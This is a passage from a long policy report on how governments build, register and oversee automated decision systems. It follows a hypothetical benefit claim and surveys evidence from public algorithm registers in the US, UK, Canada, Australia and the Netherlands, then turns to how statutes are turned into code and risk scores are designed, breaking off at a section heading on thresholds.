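# What Is Known and Not Known About How Governments Design, Control and Use Automated Decision Systems

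## What public automated decision systems are and what counts as evidence about them

An automated decision system (ADM system) is software that makes an official decision about a person or case, or produces an output that officials use to make one. Governments use ADM systems to work out tax bills, check travellers' identities at borders, rank applications for public housing and estimate the chance that an offender will reoffend. The practice predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. Australian social security law has let computer programs make decisions since 2001, and *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), by the country's Attorney-General's Department, reports that 46 statutes have such provisions.

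*Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024), which set out to map the systems of one Australian state, found no single accepted definition. The definition above is broad, like that of the New Zealand Law Commission, which began a review of the subject in April 2026. The Commission includes final decisions, recommendations, scores that inform a decision, and the sorting of information beforehand. The breadth matters because Australian courts generally treat only the last, determinative step as a "decision". A score that sends a claim to fraud investigators can determine much of what happens next without being a decision in law.

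### Four kinds of system

The simplest systems apply fixed rules written in advance, in the form "if X, then Y". A common example is a benefits agency's payment calculator, which takes a claimant's income and household, applies the formula in the legislation and produces a rate. The same inputs always give the same result, and anyone with the formula can check it by hand.

Record matching compares what a person has told an office with what that office or another one already holds. For example, when Dutch residents report a change online, a municipal system checks their personal details and address so that simple requests go through faster, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a national list in which public bodies describe their systems. Deciding what to do when records disagree is harder than comparing them, because a mismatch may mean a lie, a typing error or a late update. Michigan's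 unemployment agency programmed its MiDAS system to treat any discrepancy as evidence of illegal conduct, and the system falsely accused more than 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, according to the book chapter *Technology and Public Law*.

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a specified outcome is. Child protection agencies, for example, have used Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback to identify cases with a high probability of serious injury or death. Many such tools use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to past cases with known outcomes and then use it to score new ones. A claimant could work out the correct payment rate from a statute, but not the correct risk score. If a family with a high score never comes to harm, that alone does not prove the score wrong.

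Generative AI produces text. A caseworker might ask a language model for a one-page summary of a forty-page medical file or a draft letter refusing a claim. Services Australia, the national benefits agency, tested Microsoft's Copilot with its staff. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* page stated at the time that the agency did not use AI to decide payments. On the wide definition, a summary still counts as an ADM output once an official relies on it to decide a case.

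In some governments, most ADM systems apply simple fixed rules, although public debate concentrates on machine learning. Australia's Attorney-General's Department describes most of the federal government's automation as "relatively simple rules-based systems". iTnews, citing Services Australia's own strategy, reported that about 95 percent of the agency's automated workflows are of this kind. That percentage does not measure how many people or how much money the workflows affect, and one scoring model may affect more people than a hundred routines for printing letters. Simple systems can also cause harm. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly pursued hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients for debts, relied on a calculation that spread a person's income evenly over time.

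### One claim, from form to appeal

A hypothetical benefit pays 800 a month, less half of any monthly income above 200. Nadia, a hypothetical claimant, earned 2,000 a month from January to June, when her employer closed, and has earned nothing since. She applies in December, after her savings have run out. Under this formula, the agency owes her the full 800 a month.

The designer gave the online form a single box for income, so Nadia must guess whether to enter the month's or the year's. She enters zero and uploads several papers, including the letter ending her employment. The software fetches her tax record, which shows 12,000 for the year and no monthly breakdown, so a line of the designer's code divides the total by twelve. This sets her income at 1,000 a month and halves her benefit to 800 − ½ × (1,000 − 200) = 400, although the statute has not changed.

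The agency runs a fraud risk score, from 0 to 100, on every claim where the form and the tax record disagree. A manager set the threshold, the score above which a case gets different treatment, at 70 after counting how many files the staff could read in a week. Nadia's claim scored 72, so it goes to a caseworker with the 400 on the screen as a recommendation. That review is her best chance of a correction, although the score was meant to detect fraud. This is decision support, in which an official receives the software's output and formally makes the decision. With a threshold of 75, the software would have paid 400 and sent the letter without anyone looking at the claim, which is full automation.

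The caseworker can override the system, meaning that she can depart from its output of 400 and enter 800, but she accepts the 400. Her decision depends partly on people she has never met. An AI-written summary of Nadia's papers leaves out the letter from the employer. The designer may have provided no field for a different amount, and the manager may want a written justification for every override and thirty finished claims by the evening.

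If Nadia's letter explains how the agency calculated her income, she can spot the mistake at once. If it gives only the amount, she may well conclude that 400 is what the law allows. If she asks for a review, a reviewer who reruns the calculation on the same data will get 400 again, but one who opens the bundle will find the employer's letter and can raise the payment to 800. If the review doesn't correct the payment, she can appeal to a tribunal, but its ruling will apply only to her payment, and the division by twelve will stay in place until someone at the agency removes it. Few people reach a tribunal. In England and Wales, internal reviews settle many more social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do, according to the Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025).

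### Discretion and the street-level official

Discretion is the room an official has to judge a case individually. Scholars of public administration call staff like Nadia's caseworker street-level officials, because they deal with the public directly and apply general rules to particular cases. Automation shifts some of that judgment to the system's designer, who makes it in advance. Dividing by twelve was a judgment about what "income" means, and the designer made it once, for everybody. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) argues that in US federal agencies that require officials to assess claims through software, the way a tool is built can shape outcomes as strongly as the wording of the rule behind it.

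Whether this is a loss depends on how officials used their discretion. The Attorney-General's Department makes a fair case for automation, arguing that benefit law is complicated and changes often, staff turnover is high, people under pressure make mistakes, and well-designed software treats like cases alike. The department also warns in its paper that software may apply preset criteria rigidly where the law requires a judgment on the merits, and that officials may lose the skill to notice when this happens. These points do not really conflict, because consistency helps when the coded rule is right but repeats the error in every case when the rule is wrong.

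Decision support covers very different amounts of human work. The department's list includes a computer that only fetches data for an official to analyse, and one that recommends a decision, which the official signs with no significant analysis. An official formally decides in both cases. Sometimes officials may not be able to depart from the output. *A new framework for automated decision-making in government*, an Australian MP's policy paper from 2026, cites reports that software calculates aged care and disability support packages and that no human can override the result.

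Nadia's claim raises four questions that apply to any ADM system:

- Who builds and controls the system, down to the line of code and the threshold?
- How far do officials rely on its output?
- Is human review meaningful, in that the reviewer has the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome, and uses them?
- How do the people concerned experience decisions and challenge them?

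### Kinds of evidence

There is less evidence on these questions than the amount of writing about them suggests. *Promises and Pitfalls of Algorithm Use by State Authorities* (Haeri, Hartmann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the research and found that most of it was conceptual and little of it drew on systems that officials used in their daily work.

Official self-reports, such as registers, transparency statements and survey answers, are the easiest evidence to obtain. They show that an agency acknowledges a system and how it describes the system's purpose, but they are weak evidence of how the system works in practice. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* promises a human "in the loop" to check AI outputs "where appropriate", which leaves open how often anyone checks and what the check involves. The NSW Ombudsman's compendium of systems in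 New South Wales used the agencies' own descriptions, which the Ombudsman had not verified. Coverage also depends on who replies. Cyber Daily reported that the survey behind the compendium identified 275 systems, while a search of websites and procurement records suggested another 702 possible ones. Weatherall and colleagues, who conducted both the survey and the search, call their work a mapping rather than a count.

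How much an outside audit can establish depends on what the auditor is allowed to examine. An auditor with the code and the case files can recalculate payments and count errors, at least for the systems and dates in the sample. A review without that access establishes much less. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), for *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on it. The OAIC did not ask the agencies themselves, and it notes that an agency with authority to use a system may not be using it. The review is good evidence of what a member of the public could find out, but not of whether any of the decisions were correct.

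Case records show what the system produced and what the official then decided, often for thousands of cases. Researchers can use them to calculate an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the two match. Nadia's file would count as agreement. But a high rate could mean either that officials checked every case and found the system right, or that they accepted its output without checking.

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which officials see the output. Any difference between the two groups' decisions then measures reliance, the change caused by seeing the output. These experiments are usually less realistic, because volunteers judge made-up files with no queue or manager, and nobody loses a payment if they are careless. A randomised trial inside a working office is more realistic, but its result may hold only for that office and that system.

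Interviews can uncover things no one thought to log, such as a shortcut that staff use to get a form accepted, or a claimant's belief that a computer's decision is final. They are poor evidence of how often these things happen, and people misremember or shade their answers to protect themselves.

Litigation and public inquiries can force agencies to hand over documents and officials to testify. Much of what the public knows about Robodebt came from a Federal Court case, which ended in 2019 with a ruling that the basis for the debts was unlawful, and from a royal commission that reported in 2023. However, the cases that reach court are not typical, because someone has to know that a system played a part, suffer enough to sue and find a lawyer. A settlement may then end the court's inquiry early, as when the Australian government paid A$112 million to end the Robodebt class action without admitting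 liability. *Technology and Public Law* observes that even after scandals on this scale, it is hard to identify the individuals responsible. In Britain, the Public Law Project, a charity, had listed 55 government tools by 2025, but the Nuffield Foundation still notes a lack of judicial scrutiny.

### Three gaps

Some facts about ADM systems are missing because nobody recorded them. For example, few agencies would have reason to log whether Nadia's caseworker opened the bundle before accepting the 400. Disclosure rules cannot reveal such facts. The agency would have to change its software to record them, or a researcher would have to observe caseworkers at work.

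Other facts are recorded but not public. The OAIC found one agency whose transparency statement mentioned a governance policy on automated decisions, but could not find the policy on the agency's website. Sometimes the secrecy is deliberate. The EU's AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk systems but puts those for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a closed section, as *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) explains. Only 18 percent of countries require disclosure of government algorithms, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). New law can help. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies must include information about automated decisions, according to the OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026).

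It can be difficult for outsiders to tell whether an agency never recorded a fact or recorded it without publishing it. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, distinguish "structural omission", where a register has no field for a fact, from "reporting omission", where the field exists but the agency left it empty. This distinction explains why a fact is missing from the register, but not whether the agency knows it. For example, the Dutch tax office's entry for software that helps calculate seafarers' health insurance refunds has "Field not filled in" beside "Impact assessment". The office may never have done an assessment, or may have done one and not entered it.

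The remaining gap is the easiest to overlook because information has been published, but it may address a different question. In 2018, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm assessment report*, a New Zealand government review, found that humans review and make almost all significant decisions in government agencies. This finding shows who formally decides, but not how often those people departed from the software's recommendations.

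## What government registers record and leave out

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers, or inventories, of government systems in September 2020. By 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative, had found 69 active registers worldwide, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*. Anyone who wants to know which ADM systems a government runs will probably start with a register, so it matters how systems get onto them.

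Suppose the agency that handled Nadia's claim has to contribute to a register. Its staff used three pieces of software on her file: the one that divided her yearly income by twelve, the one that scored her fraud risk, and the language model that summarised her papers. For each to appear in the register, a law or policy must cover it without exempting it. The form must also include a question about the relevant facts, an official must answer it, and someone must publish the answer and keep it up to date. Each of the three would probably fail to meet a different one of these requirements.

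### How a system reaches a register

Many governments keep no register at all. In an OECD survey that Das and Guha cite, 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government, but only three had a compulsory list of uses. Another ten had lists that agencies could choose to contribute to. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found some commitment to responsible AI in 126 of 135 countries, but few of them require public bodies to disclose their own systems.

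Where a duty to register exists, its wording determines which software counts, and most lists cover only "AI". The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act give linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods behind many risk scores, as examples of what is not AI. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, can count as AI. The guidelines are not binding, and they state that no complete list of what meets the definition is possible. The line of code that halved Nadia's benefit was a division by twelve, which would hardly qualify as AI on any reading, so it would not appear on a register limited to AI. The income averaging behind Robodebt probably wouldn't have appeared either. The UK's standard is wider and applies to "algorithmic tools", simple or complex. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and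 Singh, 2026) reports that about a tenth of the tools registered under it are rule-based classification systems.

Officials can also keep a register's scope narrow by choosing what to list. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* summarises a critique by Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who found that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontentious city services and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

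Formal exemptions leave out many of the same systems. The EU keeps entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control in a closed section of its register. In Australia, most federal agencies must publish a statement about their use of AI, but the policy exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies. It only encourages corporate Commonwealth entities, which include many public bodies outside the main departments, to take part. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) describes these limits. British bodies may leave out whatever they could refuse to release under freedom of information law. The system that gave Nadia's claim a fraud score is the sort that an agency would try to keep off a public list on these grounds.

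Enforcement is weak even for systems that are clearly in scope. In Britain, nobody outside the reporting body checks an entry, and a department that leaves a tool off the register can keep using it without penalty. A House of Lords committee argued in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews and some form of penalty for missing or incomplete entries. Pi and colleagues contrast this weak enforcement with China's, where the law requires a company to register a public-facing algorithmic service before launching it. That gives the Chinese regulator leverage, but the requirement covers private firms rather than government agencies, and the public sees only a short summary of each filing.

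Entries also go out of date. In 2022 the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces registered a tool for grading the risk of future domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. In 2025 the entry still had no assessment and did not show that the forces had put the project on hold. British bodies must update an entry after a "substantive" change, but they decide what counts as substantive and have no deadline.

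### What 8,368 records contain

To compare registers across countries, Das and Guha searched in June and July 2026 for national lists that named individual systems, and found 17. They dropped the Australian, Chinese and Indian lists because they could not obtain the underlying data. They added two international collections to the remaining 14. The larger, Public Sector Tech Watch, has records from over 1,400 organisations in and around the EU. This gave them 8,368 records covering 72 countries, with some systems appearing more than once. They left out registers run by a single city or agency.

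Each list uses its own form, so the researchers sorted the questions into 23 common fields. For example, they put "human review required" and "human involved in the final decision" under human involvement, although an agency could truthfully answer the two differently. They then recorded which fields each list had and how often agencies had filled them in.

All 16 lists had fields for the system's name and the organisation responsible, and most had a description, the type of technology and the stage of development. Few went much further:

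- Only the US inventory had a field for appeals.
- The Dutch and US lists had a field for risks.
- The French and Dutch lists had a field for the legal basis.
- The French and US lists had a field for evaluation by outsiders.

A person in Nadia's position would need these facts to contest a decision, but most national lists wouldn't include them even if every agency had filled in the whole form.

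Agencies often leave fields blank. Das and Guha looked at 187 combinations of a list and a field. In 115 of them, every record had an answer, and in 24, fewer than half did. The US inventory had the longest form, with 21 of the 23 fields, and the lowest average completion, at 55 percent. Argentina's list was 100 percent complete but had only five fields. A completion rate is a poor measure of openness because a government can reach 100 percent by asking for very little. It also doesn't measure whether the answers are true or informative.

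The totals are also hard to compare, since a government may have a longer list only because it counts projects at an earlier stage. Of the records that gave a stage, half described systems in operation, 27 percent systems in development and 17 percent pilots. In the Dutch register, 91 percent of systems were in operation, while 44 percent of those in Canada's register were still in development.

The researchers tested whether two lists for the same country named the same systems. Software proposed 490 possible matches between national lists and the international collections. The researchers checked these by hand and accepted 81. The table gives the results for the four countries they could compare with Public Sector Tech Watch.

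| Country | Records in national list | Records in Public Sector Tech Watch | Confirmed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |

The Norwegian lists agree fairly well: three-quarters of the shorter one appears in the longer. The two British lists are almost the same length but have only six confirmed systems in common. The researchers will have missed some matches, because the same tool can have two names or be described in two languages, but they would have to have missed about sixty for the British lists to share even half their entries. The low overlap means that neither list is close to complete. It does not mean that either is wrong, since the compilers used different definitions and sources.

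Independent searches also suggest that official registers are incomplete. One in New South Wales found far more possible systems than agencies had declared. The people who compile these lists don't depend on agencies' willingness to report, but they may count tools that an agency bought and never used.

### Three years of the US inventory

The US federal inventory is the largest national list in the comparison and the only one that researchers have tracked closely over time. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions, in which the number of entries rose from 710 to 2,133 and then to 3,611. Better reporting may explain part of this growth. In a 2023 review that the study cites, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data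 in 15 of 20 agency inventories.

Tracking a system from year to year was difficult because the 2024 file had no identification numbers and agencies often renamed their entries. The researchers matched identical titles first, then had software score the similarity of the rest, and reviewed the most likely pairs by hand. They linked 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025. An unmatched entry may be a new system or an old one under a new name. When comparing answers, the researchers used only questions that the rules required an agency to answer in both years, so that they would not mistake a change in the rules for a change in candour.

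The questions themselves changed a good deal. The public file had 10 columns in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025, when agencies reported under a new administration's guidance. The 2025 form no longer had questions about:

- how agencies notified people that they were dealing with AI,
- whether people could opt out in favour of a human,
- what the agency had done about differences in performance between demographic groups,
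- whether the system could act without direct human involvement.

The 2025 form also dropped a question on documentation. In 2024, agencies had reported complete documentation for only 17 percent of entries. But the form added other questions, including one on training for the system's operators and one on the reasons behind some classifications.

These classifications determine how much else an agency has to report. In 2025 a single label, "high-impact", replaced the 2024 labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". It applies when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to answer the questions on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses already in operation. Each agency assigns the label itself, so it effectively decides whether it has to answer those questions.

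Of the 272 matched systems that agencies had placed in the top categories in 2024, 228 became high-impact uses in 2025 and 44, about one in six, did not. Agencies put 16 of the 44 under "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written justification. They put the other 28 under "not high-impact", which requires none, and gave no reason for 18 of them. Some of these changes may have been right, since the definition had changed and a few of the systems may have too. Readers cannot check, because even the written justifications are often generic. Across the whole inventory, the 109 justifications in the "presumed" category used only 69 different texts. The Department of Justice used one sentence, which restates the official definition, for all 32 of its entries there. One of those entries was LexisNexis Accurint, whose outputs the department described identically in both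 years.

Agencies also disagree about how to classify the same tool. PATTERN, which scores the risk that a federal prisoner will reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

Some answers disappeared even where the question and the classification stayed the same. On four questions required in both 2024 and 2025, the Department of Justice supplied 89 percent of the new answers in 2025, while the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84 percent of those that disappeared. In 2024 Veterans Affairs described the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the inputs. In 2025 it left the questions about data blank, although there is no indication in the inventory that the score had changed. The information available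 to readers about a system therefore depends heavily on which department runs it.

Other answers were replaced by contrary ones, again without explanation.

In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported a process for contesting its Hurricane Score, which can lead officials to set stricter or more lenient requirements for an individual. In 2025 it said that the law does not allow an appeal.

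Agencies reported much less about everyday office AI in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 an agency that used a commercial product for a common task, such as summarising a long report, made an entry for that use. In 2025 a separate file instead recorded whether each agency used commercial AI for each of 20 tasks. The share of agencies that reported using it to summarise long reports rose from 39 to 87 percent, perhaps partly because one "yes" now covered a whole agency. Of the 45 agencies in the file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, but the form had no questions about data or oversight. The model that left the employer's letter out of Nadia's summary would appear in this file, if at all, as a "yes" for summarising.

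Das and colleagues used the central files as they stood in April 2026, and some agencies have since updated their own lists. Veterans Affairs completed its risk-management answers for most systems, and Homeland Security retired the Hurricane Score in July. The researchers recommend permanent identification numbers, a stated reason for every reclassification, and separate codes for answers that are blank, pending or legally withheld, none of which would require agencies to reveal anything new about how their systems work.

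### Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard began in 2021 as a voluntary scheme and became mandatory in February 2024 for central government departments and some other national bodies. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Pi and colleagues report that the register had fewer than ten records in 2022 and roughly eighty by 2025. Das and Guha counted 133 in mid-2026. The mandate clearly had an effect. British bodies also fill in nearly every field. The Public Law Project's independent list was shorter in 2025, but the totals don't show how many tools appear on only one list.

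Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 bodies. The federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies, and the register doesn't show whether the others have no AI or did not report it. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries for *Bureaucratic Silences*. About 86 percent of the systems were for government employees rather than the public, and 44 percent were still in development. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. The descriptions focus on technical capabilities and time saved, and often include little about errors or how staff are supposed to use the output.

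The study also notes that the register lists no system called Chinook. Immigration officials use this tool to process applications for visas and for study and work permits, and it has been widely criticized. The department may have left it out or listed it under another name, and an outsider cannot tell which. Canada separately requires departments to assess the impact of their automated decision systems and publish the results. But when researchers at Western University compiled their own list of 303 automated tools, they found published assessments for only 4 percent of them. Some of those tools may fall outside the rule, so a missing assessment is not necessarily a violation.

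Australia has a federal library of AI uses, but only members can open it. The public has to rely on what each agency puts on its own website. Four of the 23 agencies in the OAIC review disclosed automated decisions: the Australian Taxation Office, Services Australia and the departments responsible for veterans and for health. Nine others mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them.

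Agencies with authority to use ADM do not necessarily use it, so these figures do not establish a disclosure rate of 17 percent. The OAIC also searched for evidence of use in other sources, such as news articles and official documents. Its agency-by-agency results show such evidence for three more agencies, although its summary gives two. Counting all three, seven agencies appear to use ADM, and four of them disclose it. People outside government cannot tell whether the other sixteen use it.

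In one case in the review, a regulator had published a statement that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight, but the OAIC found that the regulator's online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may well have been accurate, because a fee calculator isn't AI, but a member of the public who read it would probably conclude that the regulator had not automated anything.

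Weatherall and colleagues examined the AI statements. In August 2025, six months after the deadline, the government had published no central list of them, so the researchers searched for them one by one and found 110. They could find none for 30 bodies that the policy might cover, and agencies that ignore the policy face no consequences. In 19 statements, the agency had repeated or paraphrased the official instructions without adding anything of substance, and in five, the researchers could not tell whether the agency used AI.

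Freedom of information law may turn out to be a stronger route to disclosure than registers. Australia's Freedom of Information Act requires an agency to publish the rules and practices it follows in decisions that affect the public. The agency must not let an unpublished rule harm a person who could lawfully have avoided the harm had they known about the rule. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner considers that the duty to publish extends to automated decisions and plans to say so in its guidelines.

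### The case for registers and the objections

The simplest argument for a register is that people cannot question a system they have never heard of. Even a short entry can prompt an investigation, and Pi and colleagues mention that Amnesty International UK used British entries when it examined police algorithms. Poor entries can still be useful when taken together, because they show which departments are buying which kinds of tool.

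Registers may also do some good inside government. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* reviews the work of the Dutch researcher Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who found that preparing an entry made civil servants ask whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. She called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". However, asking these questions does not guarantee that anyone changes the system. She also found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5 percent of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Cath and Jansen worry that a sparse register does harm, because it lets a government appear accountable without any independent check.

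Security is the main reason agencies give for withholding information, and sometimes it is a good one. If the agency in Nadia's case published its fraud threshold and the weight of each factor, a dishonest claimant could adjust a form to score 69. That is a reason to withhold the threshold and the weights, but a much weaker reason to conceal that the score exists, which law permits it, or where a wrongly flagged person can complain. Blanket exemptions for policing and migration go further than the security argument supports, and they cover areas where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. An agency can instead publish an entry and mark particular answers as withheld, as the US Department of Labor did for some of its systems.

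The objection that registers take too much work is harder to dismiss. Someone has to collect the facts, clear them with lawyers and suppliers, and do it again when the system changes. The US experience suggests that agencies can leave much of a long form blank. Das and Guha propose a short core for every system, such as its name, owner, stage and date of last update, with further sets of questions on matters like risk and appeals. A government could reserve the longer form for systems that decide people's benefits or liberty. The extra work should be modest, because an agency that runs such a system ought to know its legal basis and complaints procedure already. The plan's weakness, also visible in the US inventory, is that somebody has to decide which systems get the long form, and the agency shouldn't decide alone.

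### Whether ombudsmen and civil society groups can use an entry

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested how much informed outsiders could learn from one entry in a Dutch city's register. This was a municipal register, separate from the national one, and the researchers kept the city anonymous. The entry described Avola, a rule-based system that caseworkers consult when they decide whether someone is eligible for welfare benefits. Eight people took part in the study: four from the municipality, two from the office of the municipal ombudsman, which mediates between residents and the city, and two from civil society organisations.

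The researchers drew a map of the system, mainly from the register entry, and showed it to six of the participants in two three-hour workshops. The participants marked what was missing or unclear. The entry covered the datasets, the relevant laws, the complaints procedure and the caseworker's role as final decision-maker. But the civil society staff could not tell how Avola applied the law in practice, what its incident reports contained, or what happened to a complaint after someone filed it. One ombudsman employee said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The entry had little information about what happened to the resident, which mattered more to the ombudsman's staff than how the software worked.

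The impact assessments were particularly frustrating. The entry listed only "yes" for whether the municipality had assessed the effects on privacy and on fundamental rights. Readers could not see who had taken part, what they had found, or which version of the software they had examined. The civil society staff thought a freedom of information request would be too difficult for most residents, though journalists and organisations like their own might manage it.

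The municipality let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. It included a question about how the city measured Avola's errors. The answer was that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The supplier may have kept better figures, but the assessment did not include them, so an ombudsman who formally requested and obtained it would not find an error rate. A municipal employee told the researchers that the city lacked the expertise or resources to do the assessment properly.

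Eight people and one system are too few to draw conclusions about Dutch registers in general, and the participants knew far more about the subject than most residents do. The city also adopted a register early and was willing to let researchers in, so entries elsewhere may well be less informative. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors reviewed Rotterdam's own register in 2024 and concluded that it was unclear whom the register was meant to inform.

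## Who designs and builds the systems

A register entry usually names one responsible organisation, but policy staff, lawyers, programmers and suppliers make the choices that determine what an ADM system produces. They decide on the legal rule or goal, the data, the outcome that a risk score predicts, the threshold, and the screen that the official reads. Few public records show who made which choice. The evidence comes mostly from experiments with programmers, interviews with buyers and sellers, and a few inquiries into systems that went wrong.

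### From statute to code

For a rule-based system, lawyers or policy staff usually write out in ordinary language what the statute requires, and programmers turn that specification into code. French agencies work this way, according to *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for legislation. The specification is the best record of this step, and an agency could publish it. No specification covers everything, so programmers settle the remaining questions themselves, sometimes without noticing that they have made a legal decision.

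*Rules, Computation and Politics* looks for such decisions in French housing benefit. The researchers could not get the source code of CRISTAL, the program that calculates the benefit, so they wrote their own version from the text of the law and interviewed the ministry officials who write that law. They identified three kinds of unnoticed choice, which they call imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. They also found that nobody in the administration had an overview of the whole area of law, and that errors in the published legal texts were normal. Without CRISTAL's code, they had stronger evidence of where a programmer has to make a choice than of which choices CRISTAL's programmers made.

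When the code is open, outsiders can find specific mistakes. The Catala researchers encoded the rules for French family benefits and compared their version with a simulator whose code was public. The simulator's programmers had missed an exception to an income cap, which does not apply to families with one child in the overseas territories. They corrected the code after the researchers reported the omission.

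A common proposal for preventing such errors is to put a lawyer on the programming team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested this by asking 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that asks people about their circumstances and tells them how the law applies. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a senior law student. Most of the finished tools gave wrong legal advice and applied a harsher standard than the statute, even when a law student had helped. The participants did not notice the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were overconfident in their tools.

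The participants were students working on a single exercise, while an agency can hire experienced lawyers and test its software for months. The researchers answer that many real projects also have short deadlines and staff with no training in the other field. They cite earlier work that found government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to keep their bids low. The experiment suggests that adding a lawyer will not fix the problem on its own, but it doesn't measure how often agencies' software misstates the law.

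Lawyers also disagree with one another about how to turn a statute into code. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) describes a checking method built around an experiment in which legally trained people coded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on what key terms meant. Agreeing on definitions in advance takes little work, and if the team writes them down, a reviewer can later check them against the statute.

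Code that correctly implements a law becomes wrong if the law changes and the code is not updated. A 2022 Australian law required a human decision-maker to consider a person's circumstances before deciding whether to change their income support, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had developed the change itself but did not build it into its processes and software, so ignorance of the law can hardly be the whole explanation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined why this happened in a 2025 investigation, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The department unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 1,009 people, according to ACS's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits*. Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of failure. None of the 61 studies reviewed in *Grading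 Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* tests both whether software finds the law in force on a given date and whether it encodes that law correctly.

### The data and the outcome to predict

The designers of a risk score start from a goal, such as reducing fraud, and have to find data and an outcome that a computer can count, because no statute contains a formula for them to translate into code.

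Some agencies rank people by hand-written rules instead of a trained model. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* describes how US officials do this for scarce housing vouchers. They choose which attributes should give someone priority, group measures such as income into categories, and decide how the categories determine a person's place in the queue. Anyone who reads the rule can see those choices. When developers train a model, they choose the past cases and the outcome to predict, and the software calculates how much weight each attribute gets.

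The past cases usually come from the agency's own files, which reflect its earlier decisions. A benefits agency, for example, mostly learns that a claim was fraudulent when someone investigates it. If its investigators used to concentrate on self-employed people, its files will contain many fraudulent claims by the self-employed and few by anyone else, and a model trained on them will send investigators back to the same group. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes the same loop in predictive policing, where more patrols in a neighbourhood lead to more arrests whatever the true crime rate.

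The choice of which outcome to predict is just as important. Child protection agencies want to know which children will suffer maltreatment, but they cannot observe this directly. Developers therefore train models to predict a proxy, such as whether someone will report the family again or whether the child will enter foster care within two years, as *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) explains. Both proxies partly measure other people's behaviour, because a new report depends on someone such as a neighbour or teacher making it, and the authorities themselves decide on or request foster placements. A model that predicts placements accurately may therefore be predicting what the authorities will do rather than how much danger the child is in.

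Even when a goal is easy to measure, the choice of which outcome to predict affects who is at the top of the list. Suppose one claim has a 10 percent chance of containing an overpayment of 5,000, and another has a 60 percent chance of containing one of 200. The expected overpayments are 500 and 120, so an agency that wants to recover money should check the first claim first. An agency that wants to find as many errors as possible should start with the second.

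Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that developers often predict the wrong thing. An employment office might allocate places on a training course by ranking job seekers by their risk of long-term unemployment. If one person's risk is 80 percent with or without the course, and the course would cut another's from 50 percent to 20 percent, this ranking puts the first person ahead even though only the second would benefit. To rank people by how much they would benefit, the office needs to estimate what would have happened to past participants without the course, which takes better data and stronger assumptions than most risk scores need.

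Policymakers or managers normally set the system's goal, and the developers, who may work for a supplier, tend to choose which database column to use as a proxy for it. A good technical document would record that choice and the reasons for it, but the agency may not have one, as the evidence on purchasing below shows.

### The threshold

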